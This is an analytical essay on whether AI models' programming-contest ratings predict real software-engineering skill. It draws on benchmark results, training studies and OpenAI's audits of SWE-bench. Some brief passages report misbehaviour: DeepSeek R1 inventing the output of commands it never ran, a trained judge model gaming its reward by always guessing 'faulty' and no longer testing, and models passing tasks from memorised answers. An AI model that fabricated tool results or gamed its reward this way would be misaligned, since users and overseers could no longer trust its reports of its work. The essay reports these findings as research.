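*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives DeepSeek V4 Pro a Codeforces rating of 3206, which would rank it 23rd among human contestants. The rating is for the model's Max setting, which allows the longest reasoning. DeepSeek tested the model on 114 problems from 14 Division 1 contests held from May to November 2025. The model wrote 32 programs for each problem, and DeepSeek simulated a contestant who submits ten of them in random order. DeepSeek scored these submissions much as OpenAI had scored o3's.

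In May 2026 the company Datacurve launched DeepSWE, a benchmark of long tasks that involve fixing or adding to an existing software project. On the launch leaderboard, *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents*, GPT-5.5 ranked first with 70%, while V4 Pro scored 8%, plus or minus 2 points.

The contrast between those two models is less informative than it looks, since DeepSeek's report has no contest rating for GPT-5.5. It does have ratings for two other models on the leaderboard:

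| Model | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3206 | 55.4% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3168 | 57.7% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3052 | 54.2% | 10% |

A 38-point rating lead means V4 Pro should finish ahead of GPT-5.4 in about 55% of contests. That's close to a tie, and 14 contests are too few to rank the two reliably. But on DeepSWE, GPT-5.4 scored seven times as high as V4 Pro.

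The three models score within four points of each other on SWE-bench Pro (middle column), which also consists of repository tasks. Those scores suggest that models with similar contest ratings are similar engineers, which contradicts the DeepSWE results. Other models also score much lower on DeepSWE than on SWE-bench Pro. Kimi K2.6 fell from 58.6% to 24%, and VentureBeat reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 39% to zero. Many models therefore lacked whatever DeepSWE measures that SWE-bench Pro does not, so V4 Pro's contest training isn't needed to explain its drop.

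V4 Pro was also useful for the work engineers do. DeepSeek collected tasks from its own staff, including new features, bug fixes and diagnostics, and kept 30 as a test. V4 Pro passed 67%, compared with 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70% for Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek chose both the tasks and the grading criteria, and each task is worth more than three points. Still, a model that could do only 8% of ordinary engineering work would not have scored 67% on this test.

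### How much of the gap is the harness

Datacurve ran every model with the same simple harness, mini-swe-agent. Epoch, which republishes the scores, notes that each model attempts the full set of tasks four times and that a timeout counts as a failure. A model could therefore lose points for reasons that have little to do with engineering skill, because it reasons slowly or because its developer trained it with different tools.

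The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives an idea of how much the harness can change a model's score. The center ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 in two harnesses, a basic command-line one and OpenAI's Codex. The largest model scored 50.5% in the command-line harness and 54.7% in Codex. The smallest went from 37.4% to 52.1%, and in Codex it overtook the middle one. A harness can therefore reverse the order of two models that are close together, but the effects here were 4 to 15 points, much smaller than the 48-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 on DeepSWE.

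In August 2026, DeepSeek published DeepSWE scores from its own harness. The same V4 Pro scored 12.8%, about five points higher than in the less favourable setup.

The leaderboard doesn't list a reasoning setting for V4 Pro, so Datacurve may have used one below Max. That probably matters little, because longer reasoning improves V4's contest results much more than its software engineering. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, switching V4 Pro from High to Max raised its Codeforces rating from 2919 to 3206, which means that Max would beat High in about 84% of contests. The same switch raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 79.4% to 80.6% and on SWE-bench Pro from 54.4% to 55.4%.

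This reverses the ranking within one family of models. V4 Flash, the small version, has a contest rating of 3052 on Max, 133 points higher than the large version on High. Yet the large version on High did better on all four coding-agent benchmarks in the report, by 0.4 to 6.4 points. The developer, release date and engineering harness are the same for both, so they can't explain the disagreement. The rankings differ because the contest rating rises more with reasoning time than the benchmark scores do.

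### What happened with human programmers

People who doubt contest results often cite a remark by Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research. He said in a talk that Google had used machine learning to find what predicted good performance among its employees, and that winning programming contests was "a negative factor for performing well on the job."

Bartholomew Furrow, who was an engineering lead for Google's Code Jam contest, explains in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017) why the study was weak evidence. It gave the same label to the winner of a major contest and to someone who had lost an uncompetitive regional round. Its features were also correlated with each other, so the score for any one of them was hard to interpret. And Google had put too much weight on contests when hiring. Furrow, for example, got an internship after one phone interview, with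 a physics degree, no experience and a good Code Jam result.

That last point is enough to create a negative correlation. *Berkson's paradox* (2015) illustrates this with a university that scores applicants out of 100 for contests and out of 100 for job performance, and admits those whose total is at least 150. Suppose the two scores are unrelated and evenly spread among applicants. One applicant in eight gets in. Applicants with a contest score of 100 need only 50 for job performance, so those admitted average 75 for job performance. Applicants with a contest score of 60 need at least 90, so those admitted average 95. The correlation between the two scores is zero among all applicants but −0.5 among those admitted.

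Norvig described a similar pattern at Google in a conversation quoted in *Interviewing* (2010). He said that among the people Google hired, one of the best signs of later success was having received the worst possible score from one interviewer. Google was unlikely to hire someone with such a score unless something else about them was impressive.

Norvig later wrote that the negative correlation between contest success and job performance had appeared in a small early data set and went away when Google gathered more data. That doesn't show that contest skill is irrelevant to the job, because selection in hiring can reduce a positive correlation among programmers in general to zero among Google's employees.

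Comparisons between AI models have the same flaw. Guo and colleagues chose what they call "strong baselines", and companies don't compare their new models with ones that are bad at everything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated 717, was in the table because it was good at other things. A table of leading models will therefore tend to understate the correlation between contest and engineering skill across all models, while a table covering many years will overstate it.

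### One ability or many

Epoch's article on Claudiness describes two possible reasons why benchmark scores correlate. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it gets improvements everywhere. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve, but the scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers work on all of them.

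There are precedents both for skill that stays narrow and for skill that carries over to other tasks. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and became good at many language tasks that had previously needed specialised systems.

A correlation of 0.73 can't show whether models' scores rise together because of a single deep ability or because developers prepare for each skill, since benchmark tables would look much the same either way. Epoch counts the second component as slight evidence for the latter, contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for. If models kept their usual order on it, that would favour a single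 deep ability. But outsiders would have trouble identifying such a benchmark, because they don't know what developers have prepared for.

In August, four months after the first version of V4 Pro, DeepSeek reported that an updated version scored 62.7% on DeepSWE, up from 12.8%. According to DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases V4-Pro-0813 and open sources Harness v0.1*, DeepSeek's figures for rival models don't always match those companies' own, but comparing two versions of V4 Pro avoids that problem. DeepSeek may have tuned the new version for DeepSWE, which was already public, but scores on other benchmarks rose too. The model card, as reproduced in FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, shows an increase from 38.5% to 61.5% on NL2Repo, another coding benchmark, and from 52.7% to 83.3% on the security benchmark Cybergym.

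DeepSeek's model lacked those abilities when it had a contest rating of 3206, and DeepSeek added them in a few months. That fits the contingent picture better than the deep one, but it isn't decisive, because the new version might have improved at contests too. The ten benchmarks that NVIDIA lists for the August model don't include a programming contest.

If research skills have to be trained for separately, they won't necessarily arrive later, but a contest win is little help in predicting when they will. The timing depends on when developers start that training and how well it works. Guo and colleagues explained that they had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because each attempt took so long to evaluate, and an experiment in AI research usually takes even longer.

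## Whether training on contest problems improves engineering

The usual evidence that contest training carries over to engineering is that OpenAI's first reasoning models got much better at fixing bugs in real projects as their contest ratings rose.

### OpenAI's models improved at both

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives Codeforces ratings for four models, and each model's gain on SWE-bench Verified over the one before it:

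| Model | Codeforces rating | Rating gain | SWE-bench Verified gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | | |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 450 | 8.1 points |
| o1 | 1673 | 415 | 8.6 points |
| o3 | 2724 | 1,051 | 22.8 points |

SWE-bench scores rose by about two points per 100 rating points at each step (1.8, 2.1 and 2.2). If contest training had caused both gains, this ratio would be useful for forecasting. OpenAI also tested the first three models on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 multi-file projects that use frameworks such as React and Django. o1-preview beat GPT-4o by about 10 points, and o1 gained another 3, reaching a pass@1 of 63.9%. OpenAI concluded that better reasoning helps with real software as well as with contests.

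That may well be true, but these results can't show that contest problems were responsible, because OpenAI changed several things at each step. It used more reinforcement learning for o1 than for o1-preview, and far more for o3 than for o1. The paper calls o1's training methods general-purpose and doesn't list the training tasks, which could have included bug fixing. OpenAI also trained o1 to use tools, but had not trained o1-preview to run code or edit files. That difference alone could explain some of the later gains.

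The size of the first gain is also uncertain. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) lists two scores for GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, 23.2% in one harness and 38.8% in Agentless, and one for o1-preview, 41.3% in Agentless. OpenAI's gain of 8.1 points implies that GPT-4o scored about 33%. If GPT-4o scored 38.8%, the gain is 2.5 points.

OpenAI's o1-ioi would have been a much better test, because it was o1 with extra contest training that added 134 points to its rating. Running both models on SWE-bench Verified would have measured transfer fairly directly, but the paper has no engineering result for o1-ioi. Even if the benchmark score rose two percentage points per 100 rating points, the expected gain would have been under 3 percentage points, which is hard to tell from noise on 500 tasks.

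### DeepSeek's contest gain was larger than its engineering gain

Comparing DeepSeek's V3 and R1 comes closer to isolating the effect of contest training. DeepSeek released the two models less than a month apart and, as Wei and colleagues point out, its reinforcement learning for R1 focused mainly on contest code and maths.

R1's Codeforces rating was 895 points higher than V3's. If SWE-bench Verified scores had risen with Codeforces ratings at the same rate as in OpenAI's models, R1 would have scored 16 to 19 points higher than V3 on that benchmark. It scored 7.2 points higher, and 3.7 points higher on Aider Polyglot. So there may have been some transfer, but at less than half the rate seen in OpenAI's models.

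R1 did hardly any better than V3 on longer tasks. The research organisation METR measures what AI systems can do on their own. Its *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* covers 76 tasks in software engineering, AI research, cyberattacks and related work. METR uses such tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, at which it predicts the model will succeed half the time. R1's time horizon was slightly over 35 minutes and V3's was slightly under 33. METR found the small difference surprising because the gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview on its tasks was much larger.

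R1 also scored about the same as V3 on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than R1 on both sets, despite its contest rating of 717.

This may be because contest training did not give R1 the abilities that long tasks require, or because R1 had them but was too bad at working with tools to use them. METR saw plenty of evidence for the second explanation. R1 had no built-in way to call a tool, so the testers told it to write its commands in marked blocks. Sometimes it wrote no command, or several at once. Sometimes it made up the output of a command it had never run. It was also poor at recovering from mistakes and could fail to debug its own code over many attempts, even though it sometimes wrote a correct medium-length program in one go.

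METR speculated that basic training as an agent could improve R1's results significantly. METR's testers had spent less than a week adapting the harness. In the RE-Bench runs, they also used V3 to give R1 feedback, so R1's score there partly reflects V3's abilities.

If R1 struggled mostly with using tools, a high contest rating could mean that a model needs only a few months of agent training to become a good engineer. The rating would then still be useful for forecasting, though not for measuring what the model can do today.

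### Contest training on its own

The purest public example of contest training is an Nvidia project by Ficek and colleagues, who used only programming problems. The gains extended well beyond a single contest, and on LiveCodeBench Pro, for instance, the small model's score rose from 17.6% to 71.6%. But the team reported no engineering results and warned that its findings may not generalise beyond competitive programming.

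A different Nvidia team did measure both. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, put three small models through five stages of reinforcement learning, one subject at a time, and tested them after every stage. Averaged over the three models, the changes were:

| Training stage | Change on LiveCodeBench | Change on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | +10.1 | +3.2 |
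| Following instructions | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Maths problems | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| Contest problems | +3.1 | +0.6 |
| Repairing bugs | −0.1 | +4.8 |

The contest stage used 9,800 problems and rewarded only programs that passed every test. It raised all three models' scores on LiveCodeBench, but changed their SWE-bench Verified scores by between −0.1 and +1.0 points. The SWE-bench scores average four attempts at each of 500 bugs, so chance could explain a change of about a point. Training on bug repair did not measurably improve contest scores either.

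The top row of the table gives a reason for caution about the OpenAI results. That stage rewarded answers that a separate model predicted people would like. This taught the models to stop rambling and repeating themselves, and both their contest and engineering scores rose. Over the whole of training, one of the models gained 14.4 points on LiveCodeBench and 11.1 on SWE-bench Verified, but the contest stage contributed only 1 of the 11 points on SWE-bench Verified. Someone who saw only the scores from the start and end of training could easily overestimate how much contest training improved the model's engineering.

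This is the best direct evidence against strong transfer, but it has limits. The models had 8 or 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. They had already studied worked examples of bug repair, which may have left less for contest training to add. The contest stage was also short, and its gain of 3 points on LiveCodeBench was a far smaller improvement than R1's gain of 895 rating points. Larger gains in reasoning could have effects that small ones don't.

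### When contest problems worked better than real bugs

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, got nearly the opposite result. They ran reinforcement learning eight times on the same 8-billion-parameter model, keeping all the settings fixed and changing only the source of the tasks. In every run the model worked as an agent, with a command line. Five of the eight sources are the most relevant here:

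| Source of training tasks | 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 23.7% | 6.7% |
| Contest problems rewritten as Python functions | 35.7% | 13.5% |
| R2E-Gym (repository tasks) | 28.7% | 6.7% |
| InferredBugs (repository bugs) | 26.0% | 6.4% |
| SWE-smith (repository tasks) | 24.3% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary contest problems | 23.7% | 7.9% |

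Terminal-Bench is a set of difficult command-line jobs, such as configuring a system or training a model.

Training on the rewritten contest problems improved repository work more than training on any source of repository tasks. The problems came from sites such as Codeforces and TopCoder. Each required writing one Python function, with no other files to read or edit. A typical description was 200 words long, and a typical solution was 20 lines.

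Ordinary contest problems, however, didn't help with bug fixing at all. They seem to have been too hard for this model, whose average reward rose only from 0.06 to 0.14 during training. The rewritten problems were hard enough to be useful practice, but the model could still solve them fairly often.

According to Raoof and colleagues, training on the rewritten problems mainly changed how the model worked. Before training, it kept cycling between thinking and searching through files. Afterward, it looked around briefly, made its change and submitted. That habit is useful for fixing bugs but has little to do with algorithms, and a model's Codeforces rating doesn't indicate whether the model has it.

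The comparison also favoured the contest problems, because the starting model had already trained on worked examples from SWE-smith and so had less to learn from more SWE-smith tasks. With only 100 test tasks, differences of a few points between sources are weak evidence, but a gain of 12 points is too large to dismiss. The team didn't repeat the experiment on a larger model.

A study of worked examples also suggests that models learn useful habits from this training rather than subject matter. Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, had a stronger model solve problems at a command line, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate it. The untrained model scored 2.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Training on contest code raised this to 6.3%, software repair to 7.0% and maths to 5.4%, with errors of around 2 points on each. The maths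 set was five times as large as the others, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair. Still, imitating maths solutions apparently helped the model about as much as imitating software repairs.

### Training on engineering itself

Wei and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained a 70-billion-parameter model only on fixing problems in open-source projects. They collected millions of past code changes from GitHub and selected those that fixed a reported bug. Given the bug report and the relevant files, the model proposed a change. Its reward ranged from 0 to 1 depending on how closely the text of its change matched the change that developers had accepted, or was −1 if the format was wrong.

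The trained model scored 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified with 500 candidate fixes per bug, and 33.6% with 20.

The model also got better at some tasks it hadn't practised. Its score on HumanEval+, a test of writing short functions, rose from 76.2% to 79.9%. On two tests of predicting what a piece of code does, it gained 11 and 14 points. Its maths score rose by 10.5 points, but most of this came from writing answers in the requested format. When Wei and colleagues accepted other formats, the gain was 2.8 points. Scores for using software libraries didn't change. So training on engineering can improve general reasoning about code, at least in a model that hasn't already had much reasoning training. The bug-repair stage in *Nemotron-Cascade*, which came after several other stages, didn't raise contest scores.

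Engineering training also carries over to unfamiliar projects. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's success rate by 8.3 points on the issues it trained on and by 7.8 points on projects left out of training. The second gain should have been much smaller if the model had only memorised the training projects. Its score on SWE-bench Pro also rose from 15.7% to 20.2%, but it still completed no DeepSWE tasks.

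Mehta, Ritchie and Chen report the strongest result for a large model in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026). They work at Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers and so has an interest in showing that such data works. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks written by experts, of which 1,000 were changes to existing projects and 700 were command-line jobs. Training made about one pass through the tasks.

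| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 1 of 20 tasks | 5 of 20 tasks |

SWE-Marathon requires an agent to build complete systems, such as a working copy of an existing product, in up to ten hours. No task in the training set was nearly that long.

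Four extra tasks out of 20 could easily be luck, and the trained model had only one run on each benchmark. The DeepSWE gain is statistically significant when measured from the team's own run of the untrained model, which scored 26.5%, but not quite significant when measured from the public score of 31.0%. Together, though, the results are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Memorisation is also unlikely, since the team collected its training tasks before DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 3 and 4, and SWE-Marathon were released, and found no overlap.

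The study has no comparison group. Surge AI didn't train a second copy of the model on contest problems, or on cheaper repository tasks, with the same reward. In earlier work from the same team, Mehta and colleagues report that training on long office tasks, with no software engineering, raised a model's score on SWE-bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%, which suggests that the subject matter of the training tasks may matter less than one would think.

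### Why partial credit matters

The reward in the Surge AI study has two parts. One is the share of the new requirements' checks that the model's work passes. The other is a gate that sets the whole reward to zero if the model breaks anything that used to work:

reward = (target checks passed / all target checks) × (1 if every old test still passes, otherwise 0)

A solution's score is the fraction of new tests it passes. For example, one that passes 3 of 12 scores 0.25. If it fails any old test, it scores 0. This way, the model can't gain by breaking old features to add new ones. The command-line jobs have no old tests, so they are scored only on the new ones.

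Contest training usually has a harsher, all-or-nothing reward rule, which causes a problem on hard tasks. The model attempts each task several times, and the training process compares each attempt's reward with the group's average and adjusts the model towards the attempts that did better. If all the attempts get the same reward, as they do when they all fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them.

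With an all-or-nothing reward, this happens when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. If each of 8 attempts has a probability q of success, then

chance that the group teaches nothing = (1 − q)^8 + q^8

For a success rate of 10%, that is 0.9^8 + 0.1^8, or about 43%. The waste grows quickly as tasks get harder:

| Success rate per attempt | Wasted groups of 8 | Wasted groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
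| 50% | 1% | Almost none |
| 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% |

One solution is to make more attempts at each task. Ficek and colleagues used groups of 16, which is practical when checking a program takes seconds or minutes but much less so when an attempt takes hours.

A model can learn more from the same attempts if they earn partial credit. Suppose all 8 fail, but they pass between 2 and 9 of the 12 checks and break nothing. An all-or-nothing reward would give them all the same score, while partial credit lets the model learn from the better ones. When Wei and colleagues rewarded only exact matches with the developers' fix, the average reward was still about zero at the end of training, and the model improved less at repairing bugs than it did with the similarity score.

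Partial credit only works if someone can break the job into parts and check each one. The experts who wrote Surge AI's tasks did this by listing specific requirements. This would be harder for a research project, where a plausible experiment that finds nothing may be worth more than a sloppy one that seems to work.

### Four ways to leave a job unfinished

Before training, Kimi K2.7 Code often came close to solving the DeepSWE tasks it failed. It failed 83 tasks in the team's own run, but its median failed attempt passed 86% of the checks for the new feature, and 84% of the failed attempts didn't break any existing tests. Mehta and colleagues took the tasks that only the trained version solved, compared the model's work on them before and after training, and found four recurring mistakes.

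The model sometimes lost track of a requirement as it worked. One task had 20 requirements, including that a tracking component provide two particular functions. The untrained model wrote both functions but put them outside the component. It passed 121 of 137 checks and failed the 16 that required the functions to be inside it.

The model also wrote tests that were too narrow. In another task, default values had to work in both named and unnamed functions. The model implemented them only for unnamed functions, tested only those, and concluded that its code worked. After training, it started with the named-function example in the specification and then tried several other forms.

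The untrained model's third mistake was breaking things it should have left alone. When it was asked to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, it did so partly by deleting two components it was supposed to preserve.

The last was relying on an unchecked assumption. The model treated a two-dimensional physics problem as one-dimensional, wrote a program on that basis, and tested it on data generated under the same assumption. The trained version instead started from an exact two-dimensional solution, worked out which input would produce it, and used the pair as a test.

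These examples come only from tasks where training helped, so they don't show how often the trained model still makes the same mistakes. But they help explain which parts of engineering contest training might improve. Contests also hide their tests, and a contestant who tests only the easy cases will lose points. When o3 wrote a slow brute-force program to check a fast one, it did much the same thing as the trained Kimi model did with its physics problem. Contests offer no practice in preserving existing features, because every program starts from an empty file. They probably offer little practice in keeping track of 20 separate requirements, since most contest statements define a single task.

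### The experiment that is missing

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of contest training on a large, current model. Such a test would start with four copies of the same model. Researchers would train one on contest problems, another on repository tasks and a third on maths, and give the fourth no extra training. They would then run the same tests of contest programming, engineering and AI research on all four.

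For a fair comparison, the sets of training tasks would have to be equally difficult for the starting model. Otherwise one set might waste far more groups than another, as probably happened with the ordinary contest problems that Raoof and colleagues used. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) shows how to match difficulty on a small scale. It compares 512 original repository tasks with 512 cleaned-up ones, and the starting model solved 48.3% of one set and 49.8% of the other. Researchers would also have to choose whether to give each copy the same number of attempts or the same computing power, because an attempt at a repository task takes much more computing power than an attempt at a contest problem.

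AI developers have little reason to train their products on contest problems alone. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), for example, describes a main stage of reinforcement learning that mixes all the subjects, partly to keep the model from getting worse at any of them. Software engineering then has a separate stage because each attempt takes so long. We can't tell from the finished model's scores how much the contest problems contributed.

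If the contest-trained copy gained nearly as much on engineering as the repository-trained one, forecasters should give contest results much more weight. If it gained no more than the maths-trained copy, maths olympiad results would be just as informative as programming contest results.

Ficek and colleagues plan to release their contest-trained models, so a cheaper test may soon be possible, in which anyone could compare the small model with the original on repository tasks. A large engineering gain would be good evidence of transfer. No gain would be harder to interpret, because it might reflect the training method rather than the contest problems. Almost all of the small model's improvement came from imitating worked solutions, which raised its LiveCodeBench Pro score from 17.6% to 70.7%, while reinforcement learning added less than a point. When Wei and colleagues tried both methods on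 engineering data, the model trained by imitation got worse at writing short functions and using libraries, but the one trained by reinforcement learning did not.

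## Debugging and changing large codebases

The login function in Django, a Python toolkit for building websites, used to query the database even when there was no username to look up. Somebody reported this, and the developers fixed it by adding two lines. The bug is now a task in SWE-bench Verified, and solving it has little in common with solving a contest problem.

### A two-line fix, step by step

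A model attempting this task gets the bug report and a copy of the whole project from before the fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup in which the model has a command line and tools for viewing and editing files. It has no internet access, and Epoch deletes the project's later history so that the model can't look up the developers' solution.

First, the model has to find the faulty code. It's in a file called backends.py, three folders down, and a search for the function's name would probably turn up many other files. Contestants never have to search, because the problem statement contains everything they need and they write their program from scratch.

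Next, a careful engineer reproduces the fault, for instance by calling the function without a username and counting the database queries. Contestants do something similar when they look for a small input that makes their program fail. But a contest problem defines the correct output for every input, whereas people who report bugs may describe only a symptom.

The model then has to make the edit without breaking other code, which contestants don't have to worry about. The function begins with code for websites where people identify themselves by something other than a username, such as an email address. If there is no username, that code uses the other field. The developers put their two lines after it, so the function stops only if there is still no username, or no password. Putting the same two lines at the top would fix the reported bug but break code that passes the function an email address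 instead of a username.

Finally, hidden tests determine whether the fix is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task has two sets of tests. The first set fails on the original code and passes once the bug is gone. The second, which has no equivalent in contests, passes both before and after a correct fix, so it catches changes that break something else. The model must pass every test in both sets.

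This fix needs no algorithm, and it isn't unusual. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-Bench Pro* that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need changes to only one or two lines. That helps explain how Claude 3.5 Sonnet could fix half of the benchmark's bugs despite a contest rating of 717.

### Solving problems and debugging other people's answers

Repository tasks differ from contests in many ways, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from debugging itself. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) isolates debugging by testing it on contest problems. Its benchmark, UOJ-Bench, uses submissions to the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese contest site where users can read each other's programs and try to make them fail. If a user finds a valid input on which an accepted program fails, the site adds that input to its tests.

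UOJ-Bench has three kinds of task. In the first, a model solves a contest problem in the usual way. In a breaking task, it gets somebody's faulty program and has to produce an input on which the program fails. In a repair task, it has to fix the program while changing no more than 10% of it. The harder versions of the breaking and repair tasks use programs that had passed all of the site's standard tests before another user found the error. These are the results for single attempts, with the harder versions in the last two columns:

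| Model | Solving | Breaking | Repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.8% | 44.2% | 48.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 25.6% | 36.9% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 20.7% | 28.2% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 18.8% | 25.4% | 24.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7% | 9.0% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 2.4% | 5.6% | 3.7% |

The models rank in the same order for solving and repairing, a rank correlation of 1. For solving and breaking, the correlation is 0.98 because the two GPT-5 settings swap places. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that breaking and repairing both depend on a model's core skill at algorithms.

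That order may partly reflect how much each model wrote, since the bottom three also wrote the least. Claude Opus 4.5 produced about 1,500 tokens per repair and Gemini about 23,600, so Claude was apparently running without extended reasoning, which would lower its score on all three tasks. Yet it passed 70% of the engineering tasks that DeepSeek collected from its own staff. The top five models still rank in the same order for solving and repairing, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. But they also differ in general ability, which could affect all of a model's scores together.

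Comparing different problems for the same model avoids this difficulty. Gemini repaired 68% of the faulty programs for problems it could solve from scratch and 33% for problems it couldn't. Some of that gap must come from differences in difficulty, since an easy problem is easier both to solve and to debug. Being able to solve a problem clearly helps with debugging, but it's neither necessary nor sufficient.

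Finding an error and fixing it were also partly separate skills. Of 216 programs, Gemini both broke and repaired 62, broke another 37 that it couldn't repair, and repaired 42 that it couldn't break. Xu and colleagues suspect that it sometimes recognises a common slip, such as forgetting that a subtraction can give a negative number, and applies the standard correction without working out when the slip makes the program fail.

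Newer models are much better at this. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67% of the harder programs in one attempt, and the best model tested broke 77%.

They also trained a small model to judge and break contest programs. At first they rewarded it only for correctly judging whether a program was faulty. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model could do well by guessing that a program was faulty, and it almost stopped running tests. The team then gave most of the reward for producing an input that broke the program. With this training, the share of faulty programs the model could break rose from 41% to 63%.

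The trained model also helped in a contest. When it reviewed GPT-OSS-120B's programs for the 2026 IOI problems, the expected score was 385 points, above the gold threshold of 361. With feedback from the contest judge instead, the expected score was 335. Part of the advantage is that the reviews didn't use up any of the 50 submissions. So training in debugging can improve contest results. Forecasters would want to know whether training a model to solve contest problems also makes it better at debugging, but neither team tested this.

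UOJ-Bench also can't show how well a model would find an error in a large project, because the problem and the program together total about 3,000 tokens, which leaves the model very little to search through.

### Why OpenAI gave up on two benchmarks

Even contest tests miss some errors. Xu and colleagues took a random sample of 4,854 programs with full marks, and GPT-OSS-120B found a failing input for 200 of them within ten attempts. The tests for repository tasks have much bigger problems, because developers wrote most of them only to check their own fixes.

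SWE-bench (2023) consists of old bug reports from 12 Python projects, along with the tests that accompanied each fix. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, kept the 500 that seemed fair, and published them in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Engineers had re-examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

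In 49 of those tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One task, for example, is to improve the diagrams that the tool pylint draws, but a solution fails unless it includes a function named get_annotation. In another 26, the tests also covered work outside the description. A task from the maths library sympy describes one bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

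If nobody could solve the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best model had already reached 80.9%.

Some models solved tasks that should have been nearly impossible, probably because the answers were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests require an edit_only option that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added this option around version 4.1. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about the tasks, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions. GPT-5.2 recalled the two-line login fix, including which file it was in, when given only the task number and part of a sentence. Live contests mostly avoid this problem by using new questions each time.

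OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, built it from 1,865 tasks in 41 projects. The average solution changes 107 lines in four files. To keep the answers out of training data, Scale AI chose public projects whose licences discourage commercial reuse, kept 858 tasks secret, and bought private code from startups for another 276.

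Scale AI also tried to prevent the get_annotation problem by adding a list of requirements to each task. One task is to make Google Books a backup source of information for Open Library, a website that catalogues books. Its requirements include the files to change, the main function to write, and what should happen if Google returns more than one match. These details make the grading fairer, but they also leave the model with much less searching to do. In one experiment, GPT-5 scored 25.9% with the added details and 8.4% without them. Some of the drop comes from tests that reject valid solutions, and some presumably comes from the loss of guidance.

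With these details, models seldom edited the wrong file. Deng, Da and colleagues had GPT-5 sort 689 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.1, and it attributed 25 to editing the wrong file and 257 to a wrong solution. Of Claude Sonnet 4's 533 failures, by contrast, 171 happened because it ran out of room in its context window and 101 because it got stuck in a loop. Both are much less likely in a contest, where the whole problem fits on a page or two.

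The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, as described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken and no longer recommends the benchmark.

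If that estimate is right, sound tasks can account for at most 70 of the 80.3 points, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. That's possible because some tests are too weak rather than too strict. The engineers found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests that would let an incomplete solution pass. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it isn't a neutral judge, but anyone can check examples like get_annotation.

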